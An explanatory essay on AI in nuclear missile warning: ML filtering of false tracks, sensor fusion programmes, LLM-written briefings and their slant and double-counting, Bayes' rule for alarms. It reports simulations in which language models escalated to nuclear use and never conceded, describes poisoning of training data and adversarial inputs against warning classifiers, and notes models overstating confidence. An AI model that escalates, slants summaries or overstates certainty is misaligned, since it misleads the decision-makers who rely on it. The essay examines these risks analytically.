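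Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity determines nearly all of the rest of its path. Its position and velocity at that moment determine where it will land, so a computer can predict the impact point within minutes of launch. But the effect of small measurement errors grows over the flight. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres finishes its burn at about 7.2 kilometres a second. In a simple model that ignores air and the Earth's rotation, an error of 10 metres a second in that speed moves the predicted impact point by about 60 kilometres. That is accurate enough to distinguish Washington from the missile fields of the Great Plains, but perhaps not a missile field from a nearby town. A glider can turn, so the computer can at best predict the area it could reach.

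The display shows the results as symbols on a map, a count of missiles, a predicted target area and perhaps a score. A language model could add a few sentences of text, which brings its own problems. Early mistakes are hard to undo by this point. For example, later steps can't restore a faint plume that the detection step dropped.

### Setting the threshold

Every step that keeps some readings and rejects others involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The number of events makes this trade-off difficult. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the Space Force's procurement arm, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Crews look at these false alarms and dismiss them, and hardly any lead to a call to the president.

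Suppose a program scores each track on how much it resembles a missile. False tracks score 0 on average and real launches score 4, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are invented, but the table uses roughly the real monthly traffic.

| Operators see tracks that score above | False tracks shown, out of 6,500 a month | Chance of missing a real launch |
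|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,030 | 1 in 740 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | about 9 | 1 in 6 |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because the two bell curves overlap. The right setting depends on how much harm each error would do, which is a question for commanders and governments more than for engineers. It also depends on the attack they fear. A one-in-six chance of missing a launch would be terrible if an enemy fired a single missile. If it fired 200, the strictest setting in the table would still detect about 168 of them, enough to make the attack obvious. A system meant to warn of a massive strike can therefore be stricter than one meant to catch a lone missile. This assumes that the misses are random, though. If the enemy used a new type of missile that always scored low, the system could miss most of them.

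Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the program has to separate real launches from false tracks more clearly. If real launches scored 6 on average, the strictest setting would still show nine false tracks a month but would miss only one launch in 740.

Better sensors alone may not achieve this. John Stengel, an executive at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the defence technology news site C4ISRNET in early 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. They detect fainter missiles, but they also pick up fainter signals from everything else.

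### Machine learning to remove false tracks

Stengel's company was developing software for the Space Force to deal with this problem. The software is a trained classifier that assesses dozens of features of each track from the Space-Based Infrared System, including motion, speed and altitude, and sorts real events from false ones as they come in. According to Sodders, a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks found that the classifier could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events.

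If that held up in service, crews would have about 1,300 false tracks a month to deal with instead of 6,500. The claim about real events is harder to judge because the article does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the mix matched the quoted ratio of 1,200 false tracks to each real one, only about 83 were real, and a filter that missed one real launch in 100 would still have about a 43% chance of catching them all. The developers may well have included far more real launches than that. The ratio also implies only five or six real events a month, yet more than 200 rockets headed for orbit in 2023, so the article's count must cover something narrower than launches.

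Human oversight depends greatly on what happens to the tracks that the software rejects. Stengel said that the system would still show doubtful tracks to the operator, who would make the decision. Space Systems Command described the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators see. Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the project, wanted to reduce operators' reading until "all they have to do is make the final decision". Stengel's description is compatible with the command's if rejected tracks go to a separate list that somebody checks. If the software discards them, operators can catch its false alarms but not the real events it wrongly rejects.

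Space Systems Command expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did.

### What is in service and what is planned

Automated detection and tracking have been in service for decades. The Federation of American Scientists reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors, but it does not say which sensors.

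The Space Force is replacing its older missile-warning ground system with FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which brings data from different satellites into one place. Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. Sodders reports in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which keeps the round-the-clock missile watch, was due to have FORGE's support by early 2027. Neither announcement describes FORGE as an AI system. It mainly organises data better, though its open design would make it easier to add machine learning later.

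The programme's managers also want FORGE to take in data from the large early-warning radars so that it can match satellite detections with radar tracks. This would save time, but it could weaken the two-sensor rule, which depends on the sensors failing independently. If both streams pass through the same software, a single fault there could affect both and look like agreement between independent sensors. Keeping a separate route for each sensor site to report its detections, as the voice conferences do now, would help protect against this.

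The new satellites will arrive later than the software. The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body that buys small satellites in large batches, plans a network of at least 300 to 500 in low orbit, some to track missiles and others to relay the data. The existing warning satellites mostly sit about 22,000 miles up, where each one constantly watches the same part of the Earth. They are few, predictable and attractive targets, and they may have difficulty tracking hypersonic weapons. Satellites in low orbit are closer to the missiles they track and harder to eliminate. But each can see a given area for only about 10 minutes, so they have to pass the tracking of an object from one satellite to the next. GAO adds that separating a missile from the background is more complex when the sensor is moving so fast relative to the ground.

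Most of this network does not exist yet. A few demonstration satellites, launched from 2023 onward, have tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight. The first operational tracking satellites are due to launch in the first half of 2027, according to the launch-schedule site Outrocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*. By July 2026, 63 of the 126 relay satellites in the first operational batch were in orbit, but Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) reports that the laser links between them had not been switched on. The Space Development Agency has ordered 72 more tracking satellites to launch in fiscal year 2029, and in its planning documents it does not commit to full capability before that batch is in orbit.

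GAO found that the agency overestimated how mature some of the technology was. GAO also interviewed officials from three military commands, including STRATCOM, and reported that nobody had asked the commands for feedback on the missile-tracking demonstrations. This is worrying because STRATCOM will have to judge what the new tracks mean.

The most ambitious plan is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. The request has a deadline of 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, and classified intelligence reports, and finds patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". It should show results within five seconds of the data arriving, and ideally within two.

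The request includes some good safeguards. Outputs must come with confidence scores, transparent reasoning and provenance, meaning a record of which sensor or source each statement came from. Bidders must also document their training and test data for the government to evaluate. But DIU wants alerts that can support a person who approves each step, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process. Software that is safe enough for one of these uses may not be safe enough for another.

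*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defence, and DIU's description of the project does not mention nuclear command. But *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses it as an example of how AI could help with nuclear warning. The project could be used that way, since the same radars and satellites serve both purposes, but so far it is a plan for a prototype.

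### Scoring the signs of war

DIU's plan would put sensor data and intelligence reports through the same software, but the reports are much harder to check. A radar echo is a physical measurement that another radar can often confirm. Strategic warning relies on indicators such as bombers leaving their usual bases or leaders moving to shelters, and each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a large exercise that rehearses for war.

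In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, built a computer model to combine evidence into a single rating of Soviet strength. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian initials for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. According to the review, the model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, based on the factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It rated Soviet strength against a fixed value of 100 for the United States. The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and would have liked 70. Below 40, they thought it would be dangerously inferior and the Americans might be tempted to strike first. By 1984 the rating had reportedly dropped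 to 45.

The rating was much more precise than the KGB's knowledge justified. No surprise nuclear attack had ever taken place, so the KGB could not test the model's 40,000 weights against a real case. More importantly, the model measured relative strength, which the KGB treated as a guide to intentions. In the early 1980s the Soviet economy was stagnating while American military spending rose, and both would have lowered the rating even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack.

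KGB officers abroad had orders to report possible signs of war, such as blood drives and lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues sent alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. It is unclear how much of this reporting went into the computer model, and historians still disagree about how close the Soviet leadership came to expecting an attack. But any pressure that shapes human reports will also affect the scores that software computes from them.

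A modern system could learn its weights from data instead of relying on experts to choose them, but it would still have no surprise nuclear attacks to learn from. It could learn what is routine, such as how many submarines are normally at sea or how often mobile launchers leave their garages, and flag departures from it. This would be valuable, and is roughly what Correll hopes for. Deciding whether a departure means an attack, an exercise or a fuel shortage would still require judgement. Agahi similarly argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political context to tell whether they are a threat.

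Combining sensor evidence and intelligence in one score can also lead analysts to count the intelligence twice. If intelligence reports suggest that an attack is likely, the software may give an ambiguous track a higher score for that reason. An analyst who does not know this might take the high score as fresh confirmation of the intelligence. Separate scores for the sensor evidence and the intelligence would avoid the problem but make the display slightly busier.

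### What the training data leave out

The lack of data from a real nuclear attack matters more for some steps than for others. Developers can train a classifier on plenty of real plumes and flight paths, because states test missiles regularly and have fired thousands of them in recent wars. But nobody has recordings of hundreds of nuclear missiles rising at once, with decoys among them, radars jammed and some satellites already destroyed. A program could therefore have an excellent record of identifying missiles but no record of recognizing the start of a nuclear war.

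Developers can fill the gap with simulation, and DIU says it will favour bidders who can generate or use synthetic data. This is sensible, since the alternative is not to prepare for an attack at all. But a simulation reflects its designers' beliefs about how the enemy would fight. If developers train and test the software on attacks from the same simulator, a good result shows mainly that the software has learned how that simulator behaves. DIU also favours bidders who can validate performance against representative operational cases. This helps with ordinary launches, but there are no operational cases from a nuclear war.

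Even in peacetime, a classifier will receive inputs unlike its training data. An ordinary classifier must choose from a fixed set of labels, so it may label an unfamiliar missile a "false track" with a high score. New satellites also cause problems, because a plume looks different from low orbit and against a moving background. Stengel proposes adding new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear, which works for weapons the United States has seen in flight but not for one first used in an attack.

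An enemy would also try to fool the system. The Federation of American Scientists lists two main methods. One is to poison the training data, for instance by slipping in mislabelled tracks so that the software learns to ignore a certain kind of missile. The other is to craft inputs that a finished model will misread. An adversary can influence the training data more easily by choosing how it conducts its own missile tests. If Russia flew every test of a new missile along one type of path and kept another for war, accurate recordings of the tests would teach American software to expect the wrong path. Older rule-based systems have a similar weakness, although an engineer can read their rules and think about how an enemy might get round them.

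An attacker usually has more reason to hide an attack than to fake one, since a convincing fake could bring real retaliation. A third party that wanted two nuclear states to fight would have more reason to fake one, so testers should look for both kinds of deception.

A program can also fail because people use it for something its designers never intended. Emelia Probasco and her colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treat scope as one of the main concerns in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, their study of decision support for commanders. In missile warning, a filter that Northrop Grumman built to spare crews some tedious sorting produces a score, and someone could easily start reading that score as the probability of an attack. A missile-defence tool would probably have a low threshold for alerts, because launching an unnecessary interceptor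 does far less harm than missing a warhead. An alert from that tool would be much too weak a basis for nuclear retaliation, but on a commander's screen it could look identical to one from a tool with a higher threshold.

### Where the gains are most solid

Machine learning can still be useful. It should do best on tasks that come up often and where people later find out the right answer. Sorting routine tracks meets both conditions, as does comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, which Agahi also suggests. A close match to a known space rocket from a known launch site could resolve an alarm quickly.

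Spotting faulty sensors may be the best example. Agahi proposes that AI could check sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to a malfunction, and notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Equipment breaks down far more often than states attack each other, so there are real failures to learn from, and engineers can usually take the part out and confirm the diagnosis. The software can compare a sensor's readings with its past readings and with those of neighbouring sensors. If one satellite reports 200 plumes and another with a view of the same area reports none, a warning on the screen could save the crew from working out under pressure that a sensor may be faulty.

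A massive attack would produce the most unusual pattern these sensors had ever recorded, especially if the enemy had damaged some of them beforehand. Software trained only on peacetime faults might classify the attack as a malfunction. It should therefore show the crew which sensor it has flagged as faulty and why, and keep that sensor's readings on the screen.

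## What an AI summary leaves out and adds

Hardly anyone outside the warning crew would have time to study that screen. The president hears a few sentences, and the officers giving the briefing may have read little more. People compose those sentences at present, but companies advertise language models for similar work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists concise briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations among the products offered to armed forces.

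### Alerts, summaries, forecasts and recommendations

A program that processes warning data can produce several kinds of output, and on a screen they may look much the same:

- An alert marks a reading that has crossed a threshold, such as a possible launch at 02:11.
- A summary restates the contents of several reports in fewer words.
- A forecast gives the chance of something nobody has observed yet, such as a 40% chance that radar will detect a missile in the next ten minutes.
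- A recommendation names an action, such as calling the president.

An officer with enough time can check a summary against the reports behind it. Forecasts are harder to check because a single forecast rarely turns out plainly right or wrong, so the officer would need a record of many similar ones. A recommendation also depends on what the commander wants to achieve. In practice, summaries, forecasts and recommendations are easily mixed. "Six launchers left their garages" is a summary, but "six launchers deployed for an attack" includes a forecast of what the launchers will do.

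A summary cannot contain more evidence about an attack than the reports behind it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let A stand for whether an attack is under way, R for the reports, and S for a summary that a program computes from R alone. Then

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; R)

where I is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Anyone who had read and fully understood the reports would learn nothing more about the attack from the summary. Summaries are still valuable, because people rarely get to read all the reports. A summary that put the two sets of photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk* next to each other would have added no evidence, but it might have revealed the warheads sooner.

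A language model summarizing reports also draws on text from its training. For example, it might add that the base also launches space rockets. That would be helpful if true, but the information could be a year old and doesn't come from current observation. If the summary mixes it with the reports, a reader could mistake it for new intelligence.

### Six reports and two summaries

Suppose a warning centre has these six reports by 02:26. The example is fictional.

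| Time | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Imaging satellite | Six mobile launchers have left their garages, destination unknown |
| 22:15 | Informant | Heard from a colleague that missile crews have lost their leave |
| 00:40 | Radio intercepts | Coded traffic to missile units has doubled, as it did before an exercise last year |
| 02:11 | Warning satellite, through one ground station | Rocket-like heat source at a missile base |
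| 02:12 | Same warning satellite, through another ground station | Rocket-like heat source at the same base, lost after 40 seconds, direction uncertain |
| 02:26 | Radar | Nothing on the usual northern path, where a missile would have come into view by 02:24; no coverage of southern paths |

The first five reports suggest an attack, and the radar report contradicts them. A language model might summarise them like this:

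> Two satellite reports describe a rocket-like heat source at a missile base. Six mobile launchers left their garages last night, coded traffic to missile units has doubled, and an informant reports that crews have lost their leave. Radar has not yet detected a missile.

Or it might produce this:

> Radar has detected nothing on the usual path, where a missile would have come into view two minutes ago. One satellite picked up a heat source at a missile base but lost it after 40 seconds. Coded traffic has risen as it did before last year's exercise, and six mobile launchers have left their garages.

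Neither summary contains a false sentence, but an officer who read only the first would probably start the emergency conference, while one who read only the second might well wait.

The first summary turns two messages from one satellite into "two satellite reports", which looks like confirmation. It leaves out that the satellite lost the heat source after 40 seconds, although the engines of an intercontinental missile burn for several minutes. It also omits last year's exercise and the fact that the informant heard the news second-hand. The words "not yet" make the radar result look like a delay, but a missile on the usual path would already have appeared. The second summary puts the radar first and leaves out both its blind spot to the south and the cancelled leave.

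A fairer version would be only slightly longer:

> One satellite detected a rocket-like heat source at a missile base and lost it after 40 seconds. Radar has not detected a missile, though it should have by now if one were on the usual path. It does not cover southern paths. Launcher movements, radio traffic and second-hand reports of cancelled leave would fit either an attack or an exercise.

This leaves the officer unsure, which is reasonable on such evidence.

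### Accurate but one-sided

Checking each sentence against its source would not have revealed the slant in either summary. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found the same problem in tests of seven models. Some tasks asked for a balanced summary of texts that disagreed. The researchers estimated how much each text had contributed by leaving texts out and measuring how much less probable the summary's wording became. They scored the imbalance from 0, where every text contributed equally, to 100, where one text contributed everything.

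When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B summarised opposing political and social views, the results were fairly lopsided, with a score of 34.5. Yet the source texts supported 92.5% of the claims in its summaries. The models' summaries also tended to draw more heavily on whatever came first. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different things with the same name, the first document contributed 69%, compared with an even share of about a third.

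Reports reach a warning centre in time order, so a model that favours early text will tend to give more weight to the reports that raised the alarm than to a radar result that arrives 15 minutes later. Developers can easily test for this by shuffling the reports and comparing the summaries.

Models also tend to understate disagreement between their sources. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3,602 medical and biological questions, each with a few research abstracts. The models usually recognised when the abstracts agreed, but they attributed 34.9% of the real contradictions to differences in study conditions. A model makes the same kind of mistake when its summary treats the missing radar detection as a delay.

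Zhang and colleagues also asked models for the better-supported conclusion in these cases. Even when the prompt disclosed that the evidence conflicted, the best model matched the expert reviewers only about a third of the time. In 69% of the failures they diagnosed, the model had not committed to a main conclusion. This counted as a failure because the reviewers had chosen questions where one side had clearly better evidence. A warning officer might prefer a model that does not commit, as long as it sets out both sides. But models may not set out both sides either. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* cites earlier research in which models summarising conflicting studies drifted towards "spurious consensus".

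### Doubts that disappear

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined how expressions of doubt change when software shortens transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Conversational hedges tended to disappear. Formal expressions of uncertainty became more common, but not enough to make up for the loss.

Written intelligence reports mostly use formal terms, so they may lose less when summarised. Voice conferences between the warning centre and the sensor sites are more vulnerable. If software transcribed and condensed these calls, an operator's remark that a track "looks a bit odd" might be the first thing it left out.

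Models may also write with more confidence than the evidence allows. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research on how models describe probabilities and reports that they tend to favor decisiveness over stating uncertainty. When Harsha and colleagues asked models in 2023 to rate their confidence in their explanations, the ratings averaged 94% regardless of how good the explanations were. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure may be out of date, but a confident tone is still weak evidence that a summary is right.

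### One source that looks like several

The phrase "two satellite reports" is misleading because it can lead readers to count the same evidence twice, which makes an attack seem more likely than the evidence supports. Language models can also make this mistake. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the news reports they were given. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the rates were 21% and 90%.

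The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims on one report and 76% on three copies, a difference that could be due to chance. A note that the copies were all reprints of one wire story reduced this to zero. The same note barely affected the two small models.

Labels and wording also affected whether the models accepted a claim. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. In the six-report example, labelling each message by its ground station instead of its satellite would hide the common source. The models handled rewording less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when three outlets reported it in different words, and still accepted 36% when told that the reports were rewrites of one story. Intelligence agencies often rewrite each other's reports, so this is a realistic danger. Software that looks for similar text would probably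 not help. The detector that Metales and colleagues built linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the versions that a language model had rewritten. Each report therefore needs a record of where its information came from, attached from the start.

Telling a model to count each source only once can make its estimates less accurate. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models problems with two sources and three reports from each. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely reports from the same source depended on each other, so each problem had an exact answer. In one version, reports from the same source had separate errors, so each report added evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 of these problems, and their estimates moved further from the right answer.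 The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in this version, but it made that model more accurate when the reports were exact copies.

Some warning reports are copies, such as two messages about one satellite reading. A second reading taken by the same satellite a minute later adds evidence because it makes a momentary glitch less likely, though it doesn't help rule out a sensor fault. A summary should therefore show how reports are related, not just merge them.

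### How often summaries are wrong

Most published measurements of what AI summaries leave out or add come from business documents and medicine. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of records from newborn intensive care, uses definitions that would suit military reports too. An omission is something in the record that the summary leaves out. An unsupported assertion is a statement in the summary that has no basis in the record. A contradiction is a point on which the summary conflicts with the record.

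The software company Vectara had AI models summarise more than 7,700 articles, each in no more than a fifth of its length, and checked the summaries for content that the articles didn't support. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with unsupported content in 3.3% of its summaries. The rate was above 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles. Vectara scored the summaries with a detector that it sells, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

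*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) found far lower rates when models explored databases and reported their findings. The data did not support 4.08% of the findings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.85% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.61% from Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was zero for most other models. Part of the gap comes from how the tests count errors. Vectara marks down a whole summary, while *Hunt Instead of Wait* counts single findings, and only those that were true but had no basis in the data.

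Some models seem to make a larger share of unsupported claims when their sources disagree. In Yang and colleagues' tests, when the sources differed only in level of detail, they supported 91.1% of GPT-5's claims and 87.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Those figures fell to 71.5% and 63.7% when the sources took opposing views.

Doctors have compared AI summaries with human ones, a fairer test than comparing them with perfection. At a Dutch hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one by AI and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the AI versions were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. The median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5 for the AI versions and 5 for the doctors'. Both clinicians reviewing a pair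 trusted the AI version in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's version in 95.5%. They rejected nine AI summaries, or 3.1%.

Human summaries are not always better, though. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI version higher in 25 of 70 simulated cases, and one clinician's summary had a significant omission. They also found 11 errors in the AI versions and labelled one a hallucination. That summary correctly reported a higher dose of a diabetes drug but invented the reason, which it gave as worsening control of the disease. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the follow-up blood test had not yet taken place. In a nuclear crisis, a summary that said "Launchers dispersed in response to the naval exercise" could be wrong in the same way, and the error would be hard to spot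 because the launchers really had dispersed.

### From hospitals to warning centres

No published study seems to have tested language models on nuclear warning reports. Wood and colleagues note that much about military AI is secret or only partly public, so they had to infer some likely uses from what is known about armed forces' needs. Figures from hospitals and businesses therefore show what kinds of error to expect, but not how often they would occur in a warning centre.

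In some ways warning reports should be easier to summarise. Many are short and have a fixed format, and Vectara's error rates rose with length. Companies have also released stronger models since most of these tests. But a crisis would produce contradictory reports, some of which an enemy might have planted. Hospital reviewers could check each summary against a full patient record, whereas the record in a warning centre is incomplete, and an hour later it may be too late to correct the summary.

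Low error rates can still mean frequent errors. If a centre produced ten summaries a day and 3.3% contained something unsupported, that would be about one such summary every three days. Most of the errors would concern trivial details on quiet days. The average rate is a poor guide to how reliable the summaries would be on a night when the reports conflict and the details matter.

### Language models in simulated crises

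Some of the most widely quoted evidence about language models and nuclear weapons concerns decisions rather than summaries. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, describes simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

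On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would raise the action by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

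At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the accident rule in his main text, but in some footnotes he describes them as GPT-5.2's choice.

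GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

The 95% figure depends heavily on the rules. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models' input included the results of earlier turns, which were evidence that restraint tends to lose. One leader's profile also described him as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. No humans played the same game, so there is no way to tell how many would have used nuclear weapons under these rules.

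Earlier simulations produced similar but less extreme results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tended to escalate, but peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in a US–China crisis. That comparison is more informative about the models themselves because people faced the same scenario.

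None of this measures how well a model would work as an analyst's tool, where it would receive reports rather than run a country and try to win territory. A model could play a reckless president and still summarise the six reports fairly, or play a cautious one and still leave out the radar. The deadline result is more relevant. It suggests that developers should test decision-support software with urgent prompts as well as calm ones, because its behaviour may change.

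### The case for forecasting escalation

Payne thinks simulations could be a powerful way to study crises if researchers first work out where language models do and don't reason like people. He does not propose that the models make nuclear decisions. Peters goes further and wants planners to use models to predict how an adversary would react, even though he cites the 95% figure.

Peters gives the example of an American conventional attack on a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. A model of Chinese decision-making might estimate a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, and a 20% chance that it would do nothing. It might put the chance of a nuclear strike at 10% for Guam and 2% for Hawaii. Peters made these numbers up to illustrate what the output could look like. Commanders would treat such estimates as one input among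 several. He argues that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict such reactions better than people.

That condition is very hard to establish, because telling a true 2% risk from a 4% one would take several hundred comparable cases, and there have been none. Payne's games give a rough idea of how such forecasts can fail. The models usually predicted their opponents well (Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000), but they did badly when an opponent suddenly changed its behaviour near a deadline. In one game, Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffing was hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat, and all-out nuclear war followed. Those opponents were also language models, so predicting them well would be little evidence that a model could predict Chinese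 leaders.

A more modest use, which seems easier to defend, would be to ask a model for reactions planners had not considered and then examine its reasoning, without relying on the percentages. This would work best before a crisis, when planners have days to look for mistakes and can consult people who know the country. The Federation of American Scientists reports that General Cotton also called in 2024 for research into the unintended pathways AI could introduce into nuclear decisions.

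Peters also wants commanders to be able to run nuclear strike options through the model during a war, to calculate which is most likely to end the conflict and which is most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response. He presents this as one input, but it comes close to a recommendation. Suppose one option had a 70% chance of ending the war and a 5% chance of bringing a full-scale nuclear response, while for another the chances were 50% and 1%. Choosing between them depends on how much risk of catastrophe a leader will accept to end the war, which no data can settle. If the software combined the two numbers into a single ranking, its designers would have made part of that choice in advance.

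More options would also give leaders more to absorb. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. Each of Peters's options would come with its own percentages, and a commander who had no time to question them might pick the option at the top of the list.

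## How likely it is that an alarm is real

Warning software may attach a percentage to an alarm as well as to the options for responding. Even if a program detects 99% of attacks, most of its alarms could be false, because the chance that an alarm is real also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. An officer might mistake the 99% detection rate for that chance. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same "base-rate trap" in mass surveillance, where flags lose their meaning if real targets are rare enough.

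### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change someone's estimate. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The prior is the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm. The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of an alarm when there is no attack.

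The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor raises an alarm in 99% of attacks, and also in one out of every 10,000 hours without an attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900, so the odds after an alarm are:

0.000001 × 9,900 = 0.0099

The probability that an alarm is real is 0.0099 ÷ 1.0099, or about 1%. In 100 million hours, there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so again about 1% of all alarms would be real.

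In a crisis, the prior might rise to one in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999. The same alarm from the same sensor then gives:

(1 ÷ 999) × 9,900 = 9.91

The probability is 9.91 ÷ 10.91, or about 91%. A prior this high implies an extremely dangerous crisis, in which the total chance of an attack over 13 days would be about 27%.

The 91% figure also holds only if false alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times. They probably would be more common, since both sides would be moving forces and might be jamming each other's sensors. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, the likelihood ratio would fall to 990 and an alarm would be real only about half the time.

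*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites several writers who think AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. This would be valuable, but an alarm in peacetime would still probably be false. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the first example to one in 100,000, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%.

Even a 1% chance of nuclear attack is nearly 10,000 times the chance before the alarm, which is enough to justify reversible precautions. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, made a similar point in *False Missile Alerts*, a June 1980 memo to President Carter. He wrote that because the bombers no longer stayed in the air, their alert level had to rise on any missile warning, however improbable its cause might look afterwards. But a launch cannot be reversed, and with only a 1% chance of attack it would almost certainly be a mistake.

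### When two sensors agree

Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If the two sensors' errors are fully independent, the odds rise by a factor of 9,900 twice:

0.000001 × 9,900 × 9,900 = 98

That is a probability of about 99%, which is why dual phenomenology is such a powerful check. The result is very different if some faults, such as a bug in software that processes both feeds, set off both sensors at once. If they share one false alarm in ten, the chance that both raise a false alarm in the same hour is:

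(0.1 × 0.0001) + (0.9 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.00001001

The first term covers shared faults and the second covers coincidences. Both sensors detect a real attack 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for different amounts of fault sharing, with a prior of one in a million.

| False alarms that the sensors share | Chance of a false alarm from both | Likelihood ratio | Odds after both alarms | Chance the attack is real |
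|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000001 | 0.9801 ÷ 0.00000001 = 98,010,000 | 98 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000101 | 0.9801 ÷ 0.00000101 ≈ 970,000 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.00001001 | 0.9801 ÷ 0.00001001 ≈ 97,900 | 0.098 | 9% |
| All | 0.0001 | 0.9801 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,801 | 0.0098 | 1% |

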